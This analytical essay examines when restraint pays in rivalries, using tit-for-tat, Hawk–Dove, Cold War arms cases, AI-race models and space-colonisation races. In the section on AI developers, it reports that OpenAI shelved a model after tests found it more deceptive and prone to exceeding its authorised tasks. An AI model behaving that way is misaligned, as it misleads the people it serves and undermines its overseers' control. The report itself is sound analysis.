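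A cleverer rival alternates, pressing on at one meeting and holding back at the next. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²), where w is the chance after each meeting that there will be another. If w is at least 2/3, neither this nor any other strategy does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation. At w = 2/3 the players can expect three meetings in all.

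Tit-for-tat can therefore restrain even a power-maximiser, if the payoffs measure power and the relationship is likely to last. At w = 0.9, a rival earns 30 by holding back and 14 by always pressing on. But a rival that cares only about being ahead can gain a lead of 5 at the first meeting, and a party playing tit-for-tat never wins it back. The rule also fails against a rival with locust-like values that enjoys the conflict itself.

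Conditional restraint also fails if a single betrayal can decide the contest permanently. Suppose a surprise attack has some chance of leaving the restrained party helpless, so that the rival collects 5 at every later meeting. With w at 0.9, the rival would collect a total of 50 if the attack succeeded and 14 if it failed, so attacking beats cooperating if the chance of success is above 44%. Conditional restraint is therefore safest where military advantages are not very decisive.

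If one of two tit-for-tat players presses on by accident, or seems to, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each then averages 2.5 a meeting instead of 3, and a second mistake can leave both pressing on every time. A party can break the cycle by sometimes forgiving a betrayal, but forgiving too often encourages more betrayals. A rival that presses on once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 at the next meeting if punished, so it gains overall by cheating if the party forgives more than about a third of the time.

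Conditional restraint can also get started among people who show none. Suppose everyone in a population presses on, so that each earns 10 from a series of meetings with w at 0.9. A few reciprocators arrive who play tit-for-tat. Each earns 30 from another reciprocator and 9 from anyone else, because it loses the first meeting. If a fraction p of its dealings are with its own kind, it does better than the population around it when

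30p + 9(1 − p) > 10

which is true if p is above 1/21, or about 5%. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made this argument in 1981 to explain how cooperation could arise in nature. A restrained party may likewise need only a few reliable partners, provided it deals with them often enough.

### When nobody remembers why the guard is up

A population of reciprocators can become vulnerable to players who always press on. Newcomers who always hold back earn the same 30 from every dealing as reciprocators do, so selection does not remove them, and their numbers can drift upward by chance. A player who always presses on earns 50 against one of these unconditional cooperators, compared with 14 against a reciprocator. If unconditional cooperators are a fraction u of the population, the first player who always presses on earns an average of 50u + 14(1 − u), which is more than 30 once u is above about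 44%.

The defectors then multiply, and the unconditional cooperators suffer most because they earn nothing from each defector, while a reciprocator earns 9. As the unconditional cooperators disappear, the defectors run out of players to exploit. If only reciprocators and defectors remain and more than about 6% are reciprocators, the reciprocators take over again. Below that level, the defectors win, and cooperation has to start again from a cluster.

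A small but steady supply of aggressors can prevent the drift, since it gives reciprocators a constant slight advantage. In societies, training and remembered history may serve the same purpose with less harm. A country that has been at peace for generations may see no difference between neighbours who would fight back and those who would not until somebody tests them. Keeping up the ability to retaliate also costs money, which the model leaves out. If reciprocators paid even slightly for it, unconditional cooperators would spread by selection rather than by chance.

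### Doves among hawks

Parties that never fight back can survive. Maynard Smith and Price explained why with a game called Hawk–Dove, in which two animals contest a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins the prize or is injured and loses C. A dove displays but retreats if the other attacks. Two doves get V/2 each on average, and a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average, since each is equally likely to win or be injured.

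If V is 4 and C is 10, hawks lose an average of 3 when they meet each other. A single hawk in a population of doves gains 4 from each meeting, while the doves gain 2 when they meet each other. A single dove in a population of hawks also does better than its neighbours, because it gets nothing while they lose an average of 3. The two types earn the same when the fraction of hawks is V/C, here 40%. If C is less than V, hawks take over completely.

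Doves persist when the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the prize, but they depend on hawks meeting and injuring other hawks. A restrained party that faces a single power-maximiser has no such help and loses every contest until the rival wants nothing more. Doves are safer among several quarrelling great powers, unless they lie between two of them.

Hawk–Dove also reverses the advice that follows from a spiral of fear. A government in a spiral arms because it expects the other to arm, whereas a player in Hawk–Dove does better to back down if it expects a fight, so it helps to look tough. Baliga and Sjöström allowed for both patterns in a later model of how a third party can manipulate a conflict. A restrained party has to know which pattern it faces before it tries to reassure a rival.

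### Germ weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. A six-month review had concluded that the weapons brought no compelling military advantage, and the country still had its nuclear arsenal.

It is doubtful how much of Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons was restraint. American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. On this view, Nixon was sending a misleading message that they had little military use. A strong state may add to its power by giving up a weapon to discourage weaker states from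 getting it. Nixon's government was also under heavy criticism for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

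In Richardson's terms, American restraint had reduced x to zero, but y kept rising. Part of the reason was ambition within the Soviet Union. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, describe how scientists persuaded Soviet leaders that the country had to catch up in molecular biology and could build better weapons by doing so. But many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans had kept a secret programme of their own. They were reacting to weapons that did not exist, and American restraint could not reassure them because they assumed the weapons were hidden.

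The same secrecy made tit-for-tat unworkable, because a party cannot answer a betrayal it has not seen. The United States suspected a Soviet violation after Sverdlovsk but lacked proof, and the treaty had no inspections. The United States did not go back to making germ weapons. The Soviet programme never gave Moscow a visible advantage, probably because American nuclear weapons would have made any attack disastrous for both sides. A party with no other means of retaliation would have taken a much greater risk by showing the same restraint.

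### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons launched from the ground and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. It would also cancel several new missiles and take its strategic bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes crews taxiing their aircraft away from the alert areas the next morning. By evening no American bombers were on alert, for the first time in more than 30 years.

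Bush invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead regardless. Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts of his own, including eliminating nuclear artillery shells and nuclear mines. He also took heavy bombers off alert and began a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush and Yeltsin announced further rounds in January 1992. Koch (2018), in a later brief with the same title, reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

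The exchange looks like Osgood's plan, except that Bush began with a very large step because he was in a hurry. In August, hardliners in Moscow had detained Gorbachev in a failed coup, and Bush's advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that the Soviet leaders' main concern was control over short-range weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Both governments were therefore giving up weapons that had become dangerous to keep.

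The cuts also required little sacrifice from either country. Bidgood and Revill report that the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from surface ships, and that the Gulf War had just shown what precise conventional weapons could do. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles during a severe economic crisis. Both countries had largely finished renewing their arsenals, whereas in 1985 the United States was still renewing its own.

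Even then, many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to win them over. Several years of earlier concessions probably helped. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush's steps took up proposals Gorbachev had made years before. Gorbachev's test moratorium, which seemed to have failed, may have contributed too. Bidgood and Revill cite Alan Collins's argument that Western distrust began to lessen because the Soviets kept to the moratorium. They also credit it with reviving talks that led to joint test measurements in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. If so, a party that shows restraint may have to wait years for a response, and needs to be strong enough to survive without one.

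The 1991 cuts were quick because they relied on weak guarantees. Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were politically but not legally binding, and that neither side could verify them. Russia has since kept several times as many short-range nuclear weapons as the United States. Even so, the United States has not reversed its cuts, which Bush had been willing to make even if Moscow did nothing.

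## Holding back in a race where speed is bought with safety

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the United States tested its first bomb in 1945. If they had been wrong, the test would have killed people in neutral Switzerland as well as in New Mexico. A party that drops out of an ordinary arms race may still be safe if it has strong natural defences or owns nothing its rivals want, but neither protects it from an accident that strikes everyone. It therefore has a stake in how carefully its rivals work, and its own restraint matters partly because it may make them more or less careful.

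### Skill, caution and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race between n teams. They had artificial intelligence in mind, but the model fits any technology where finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

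A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking fewer precautions. If μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

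When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, lowering safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, all teams choose full safety.

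If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everything, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. The best team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
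|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Five teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and teams that know they are close push each other to take fewer precautions. But learning everyone's capability may reveal that one team is far enough ahead to be careful and still win. This calming effect is stronger in the table's first row. In the third row, where skill matters more and the teams hate each other, publishing everyone's capability nearly triples the risk.

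Adding teams to the race usually makes the outcome worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race to build artificial general intelligence, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

### What one team's pledge does

In one example, two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, they know each other's strength, and e is 0.5. To win, the trailing team must set its safety more than 0.1 below the leader's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team could win at just under 0.5, which is worth about 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the trailing team would undercut. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2. The trailing team could then win only at just under 0.1, which is worth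 about 0.1, no better than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets from letting the leader win. The leader wins and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider pledges, but the effect of one can be worked out from their rules. If the trailing team binds itself to full safety before either side chooses, the leader can also use full safety and still win, so the risk falls to zero. The trailing team loses a race it would have lost anyway, but its payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The pledge has to be binding because, once the leader has adopted full safety, the trailing team could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.9, and winning that way is worth much more to it than 0.5.

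A pledge by the leader has a different effect. The trailing team overtakes it at a safety level of just under 0.9, and the risk of disaster is 10%. The leader gives up the prize and is still better off, because a careful rival's victory is worth 0.45 to it and its own reckless victory was worth only 0.2. With a longer lead this reverses:

| Lead | Risk with no pledge | Risk if the trailing team pledges | Risk if the leader pledges | Leader's payoff without its pledge | Leader's payoff with its pledge |
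|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A leader with a lead of 0.4 was already fairly careful before pledging. Its pledge lets the trailing team win, and that team must cut its precautions by 0.4 to overtake. At this level of enmity, the leader's pledge raises the total risk when its lead is between a third and a half. If the lead is more than a half, the trailing team would rather let a careful leader win than take the risks needed to overtake it, so the leader can be fully safe with or without a pledge.

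If a party regards its rival's victory as no better than a disaster, e is 1 and the party gains nothing from either pledge. The trailing team's pledge still removes the danger, but the team does not value the future that results. The model also assumes that both sides dread a disaster equally and choose their precautions only once. If the rival cares less about disaster than the restrained party does, a pledge may leave more danger than these figures suggest.

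### Safety research that backfires

Real competitors can also wait until they understand a technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied when states deploy a dangerous technology before learning how to reduce its risks. They found that making the technology safer may not make the race safer, because states respond by taking chances they used to avoid.

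In a simplified case, a trailing state that waits expects its rival to win safely. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning and some chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the rival wins. With e at 0.3, the rival's safe win is worth 0.7 to the state, so waiting is worth 0.7. Deploying with a 15% chance of disaster is worth 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.7, or 0.685, so the state waits. If researchers cut the chance of disaster to 10%, deploying becomes worth 0.72, so the state deploys and the total risk of disaster rises from zero to 10%.

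If e were 0.6, the same state would already have deployed at 15%, and the research would have reduced the danger. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when it makes a technology just safe enough to tempt states that were holding back.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong's older model, in which a shorter lead always means more danger. They find that this is true if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, because such a state does not use the risky technology until it catches up. But a hostile state that is slightly behind will gamble on the technology before catching up, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A restrained leader that withholds its safety knowledge from such a rival to stay ahead may therefore put itself in more danger.

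### When developers copy the winners

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model developers who copy whoever is doing well rather than work out an equilibrium. A developer must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. Safe developers complete one step per round, while unsafe ones complete s steps but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

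If s is 1.5, p is 60% and the prize outweighs any income along the way, the average payoffs per round, measured as multiples of the prize divided by the number of steps, are:

| | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if it earns more against an even mixture of the two types, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation leads to an unsafe industry even though every developer would prefer a safe one. Han and colleagues report the same result when a setback also hits the other developers in the race. They count only the developers' own payoffs as welfare, so harm to bystanders would be a reason for caution even below 33%.

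Copying the opponent's last move works well when the same players meet many times, but it does not help in a short race. A developer that starts safely and then copies its rival is half a step behind after one round. From then on both move at the same speed, and the rival takes the prize. Conditional restraint does better in long races, where the income from each round matters more than the prize. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) describes a way out of the short race, in which developers can choose to pledge to act safely and face sanctions if they break the pledge.

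Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs for money. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The opponent's last move did seem to matter, as the odds that a player would play unsafely rose by roughly 80% if the opponent had just done so.

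The researchers looked for this pattern only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The evidence for the effect in their title is even weaker, since falling behind had a statistically significant effect in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Each setback also affected only one player, so the players never had to weigh a disaster that would strike both of them.

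### When slowing down alone pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, so one can slow down and see how the other responds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β.

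Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half, and the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the technology is ahead of safety knowledge. If both firms slow to the pace of safety knowledge, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 percentage points of yearly profit growth. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α, or 10 points. These two numbers are the thresholds in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 10%, they may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

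In the middle range, a leader that slows down alone gains only if its rival also slows after catching up. Slowing down to find out whether it will can be reasonable, because the leader may lose little if the rival keeps racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that is slightly ahead slows down, finds that its rival will not, and starts racing again. It ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

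In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a trailing firm cannot reduce the risk directly, because the risk depends only on the most advanced technology. Slowing down may even do harm, since a leader is more willing to wait for a rival that will soon catch up. Armstrong's model implies the opposite. There, the leader cuts corners for fear of being overtaken at the finish, and a pledge of restraint from the team behind removes that fear. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish, and the leader hurries because a bigger lead brings more profit. A restrained party in second place therefore needs to know whether its rival is hurrying to avoid being overtaken or to profit from a bigger lead.

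Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms discount future profits at 15% a year and the risk of disaster is 5.5%, they can keep each other to the slower pace only if progress stays hidden for about a year at most. If it stays hidden longer, a firm gains by racing in secret and building a lead before its rival can react. At a risk of 7.5%, the limit rises to a little over six years, because a firm that cheats also has more to fear from a disaster.

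In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops racing cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain, even though both would have stopped if each could have seen the other stop. But faster news can backfire when each firm doubts that the other is rational, because each then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

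*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. This could happen if a party believes its rival will deploy next year with a 30% chance of disaster. Deploying this year with the same chance then adds nothing to the danger and wins the prize. Restraint makes sense only if the party thinks that holding back would change what its rival does, or that the rival's version would be safer.

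### AI developers

The heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," according to Fudenberg and Koh. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon voiced support. Written policies are somewhat better evidence than such statements, which are easy to make.

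Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

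This is conditional restraint, and in principle the threat of a lower standard could discourage rivals from cutting corners on safety. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial reason to decide that they are not. The clause permits a lower standard, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has adopted one.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this unilateral pledge. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy still provided for delay if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In Armstrong's model, a pledge does the most good when the developer is behind, which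 is when the new policy requires less of Anthropic. The change of policy does not show that Anthropic went on to release a model the old rules would have stopped.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that restraint slows a developer down. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

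OpenAI probably lost little by withholding GPT-6.1, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers might also have disliked a deceptive model that overstepped its instructions, and to that extent OpenAI lost nothing. The November release alone does not show that OpenAI abandoned its restraint, because OpenAI may have held Astra to the same standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

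On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

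Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it as the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If he is right, a company could stay under the agreed limit and keep racing by other means. Its rivals might not notice until it released the result, and by then it could be too far ahead for them to catch up by racing in return.

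## Competing for resources that nobody yet owns

Even good defences do not gain a party new resources. Most writing on races for unclaimed resources is about outer space, where almost everything is still unclaimed. The best-known model is in Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He supposes that many colonists spread out between the stars for a very long time, and asks which will end up in front.

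### One surviving seed per colony

Hanson's colonists travel in "seeds", craft that carry whatever they need to start an economy. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land owns the oasis, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

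Suppose a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, so that each colony founds N/A new ones on average. Hanson argues that N/A must be 1 at the leading edge. If colonies there founded two each, some could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or aim at more distant stars and lose more seeds on the way, without dying out. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The front keeps speeding up until going any faster would lead to extinction, at which point a colony that launches a thousand seeds loses 999 of them on average.

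Once the front has settled into a steady speed, Hanson's conditions imply that

1/w = 1/v + m/g

where w is the speed of the front, v is the speed of the seeds, m is the fraction of seeds that fail per light-year towards the end of a flight, and g is a colony's growth rate when it launches. The left side is the number of years the front takes to advance one light-year. Flying takes up 1/v of those years, and growing enough to replace the lost seeds takes up m/g.

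If seeds fly at 0.9 times the speed of light, 1% of them fail per light-year and colonies grow at 5% a year, the front moves at 0.76 times the speed of light. A party that spends a fifth of its growth on festivals grows at 4% a year, and its front moves at 0.73 times the speed of light. It takes 5,000 years longer than its rival to travel 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, and by then its rival has taken the best oases.

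Colonists who fall behind use up whatever they can find trying to catch up. Hanson compares the colonization front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched".

He needs many assumptions to reach this result:

- Colonists differ in their values, or their values mutate, and each colony chooses its own strategy.
- The race lasts for many generations of colonies, and colonies resemble their ancestors.
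- The first seed to land keeps the oasis, and the cost of defending it makes no difference to the race.
- Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same technology.
- Oases are much alike and evenly spread.
- A seed that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another.
- Colonists care about the average result and do not mind risk.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson also assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. He gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

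The assumption of many generations matters most for a restrained party, because selection takes many generations to remove those who are only slightly slow. If a probe could reach any star in the galaxy in one or two voyages, selection would have only one or two chances to act. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that a civilisation using the Sun's full output would need about six hours to launch probes at every reachable galaxy, or 11,000 years on their most pessimistic assumptions. If probes can survive such journeys, Hanson's front may never form.

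### Four days late after ten billion years

In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's argument by imagining two civilisations that start to spread at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can keep up by spreading as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then creating the lives they value.

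A probe that can navigate between galaxies and copy itself must already carry an enormous amount of information. Shulman suggests that instructions to create happy lives after the race might add only a billionth to that amount. The engines, factories and shielding might outweigh the memory many times over, so the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts and would arrive about four days later.

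Arriving four days late is harmless only if luck affects arrival times by much more than that. Shulman thinks it would, since stars are unevenly spaced and probes would hit dust and rocks. Suppose that each side's arrival times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 years. The Eudaimonians then win practically half of the galaxies that both sides are racing towards. If they spend 1,000 years thinking before they launch, they win only 24%, and if they spend 3,000 years, less than 2%.

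Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has warned that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect more at a disadvantage. Shulman's plan offers a partial remedy. The probes could carry orders to obey messages that arrive later, so a party could launch at once and reflect while they were in flight. It would have to make sure that nobody else could send the probes false messages.

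The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for any ship to reach them, so a speed handicap of one trillionth is too small to decide the race. If the Eudaimonians began 10 light-years ahead, the Locusts would catch up only after 10 trillion light-years. In an endless universe they would eventually do so, and could then surround the Eudaimonians. But a ship that left today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away, and Shulman puts the limit for real probes at a small number of billions.

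Expansion also shrinks the volume that a party can reach if it waits, though very slowly. The limit moves inwards by about one light-year a year, so a party that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of that volume. Delay is dangerous because rivals could take nearly everything in that time.

Hanson agreed with much of this. He wrote that a party that controls a large part of the front at the start can end up controlling a large part of whatever remains unburned. But it first has to compete as hard as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only when that oasis is too far behind the front to affect the competition there. He thought this would take great foresight and self-control. It might be easier to build patience into a probe than to find it in a person, provided that the probe's descendants kept to their instructions.

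Somebody also has to want to build such probes. One sceptic objected that their makers would get nothing from happiness in distant galaxies, and that simple replicators would be easier to make. Shulman answered that the first launches would take a huge effort by many people, and that it would be hard to excite anyone about a machine that only makes more machines.

### What the front leaves behind

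Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests another way the Eudaimonians could survive. Colonists on the front can leave a few settlers at an oasis using only a tiny fraction of the oasis's resources, and selection works only weakly against this. If the settlers can hold off later arrivals, a region's long-run population depends on which colonists left settlers there. Suppose the Eudaimonians and the Locusts each make up half of the front, and that the Eudaimonians leave settlers at 10% of their oases and the Locusts at 1%. The Eudaimonians then hold 91% of the settled oases.

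The front may also pass over resources that a patient civilisation would value. Hanson's colonists ignore anything that yields returns too slowly, which could include most starlight and most of the matter in stars. A second wave of slower colonists could use these. If both waves start from the same place and the second moves at 79% of the first's speed, it will have reached about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. Hanson admits that he has hardly studied slower waves of colonists with different preferences.

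A restrained party cannot count on leftovers if its rivals can burn stars quickly. Hanson's title suggests that a race would destroy most of what the racers want, but he does not estimate how much would be lost. His model is compatible with a colonization front that uses up nearly all the resources it reaches, or only a millionth of them.

### Burning one galaxy to win another

In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, a thread from 2026, Wei Dai discussed the possibility that racers burn a great deal. His model has two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn some of what it owns to win a bigger share of the new galaxy. If A burns cA and B burns cB, A ends up with

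U = (0.5 − cA) + cA/(cA + cB)

The first part is what A keeps of the old galaxy. The second is A's share of the new galaxy, which follows Tullock's contest formula with a decisiveness of 1.

A gains by burning a little more as long as cB/(cA + cB)² is greater than 1. When both players burn the same amount c, this expression equals 1/(4c), which falls to 1 at c = 0.25, so they stop there. Each has then burned half its original holdings and ends up with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy without racing, each would have had 1.

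| | A burns | B burns | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **They split the galaxy by agreement** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Both race** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **A commits to burning only 0.1** | 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.716 | 0.968 |
| **B is a locust and burns everything** | 0.207 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.707 |

If A commits to burning only 0.1, B's best reply is to burn 0.216. A's restraint lowers its own result by 0.034 and raises B's by 0.218. Together they burn 0.316 instead of 0.5. A might choose this if it values the surviving resources no matter who owns them. But A's share of what remains falls from 50% to 43%, which leaves it weaker in the next race.

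If the locust burns 0.5, A does best to burn 0.207, which leaves it with 0.586, slightly more than the 0.5 it would have if it stayed out of the race. The race can be repeated for one new galaxy after another, with the locust always burning all it has and A always burning the amount that leaves it with the most after that round. A then burns less each time, and its holdings level off at about 0.62. The locust ends up taking almost all of every new galaxy and burning it to reach the next.

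The result depends on decisiveness, m, which measures how much extra burning helps. Two ordinary players each burn m/4 of a galaxy. At m = 0.1, each burns only 0.025 of a galaxy, a twentieth of what it owned. At m = 2, each burns everything it owned, and the new galaxy leaves them no better off than if it had not existed.

### Faster ships and more ships

Greenblatt doubts that burning more resources would win a much larger share. His tentative view is that a civilisation could send a vast number of probes at close to the maximum speed for a very small fraction of its resources. The energy needed to reach a speed v is (γ − 1)Mc², where M is the ship's mass, c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). It rises steeply near the speed of light, while the time saved shrinks:

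| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Energy, as a multiple of Mc² | Time to cross 2.5 million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.778 million years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 2.525 million years |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 2.503 million years |

Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes three and a half times as much energy and saves less than 1% of the travel time. A civilisation that could use the whole output of a star like the Sun, with no waste, could launch about 700,000 one-tonne ships every second at the lower speed. If each ship had to carry its own fuel for braking, it would weigh at least 14 times as much at launch as on arrival, but the civilisation could still launch about 50,000 a second.

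Dai replied that a player could spend the extra energy on more ships, including warships, instead of more speed. This is a good answer if luck decides who arrives first. When every ship has the same chance of being first, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the ships, as the formula assumes. Reducing the energy each ship needs then does not reduce the waste, because each side sends more ships.

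The time available may limit the waste instead. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so colonists racing on starlight for a million years could use only about 0.01% of what it will ever give off. If neither player in Dai's model could burn more than 0.01 of a galaxy before the race ended, each would burn that much and end up with 0.99 of a galaxy. A locust would face the same limit, so a player willing to burn as much would get half of the new galaxy.

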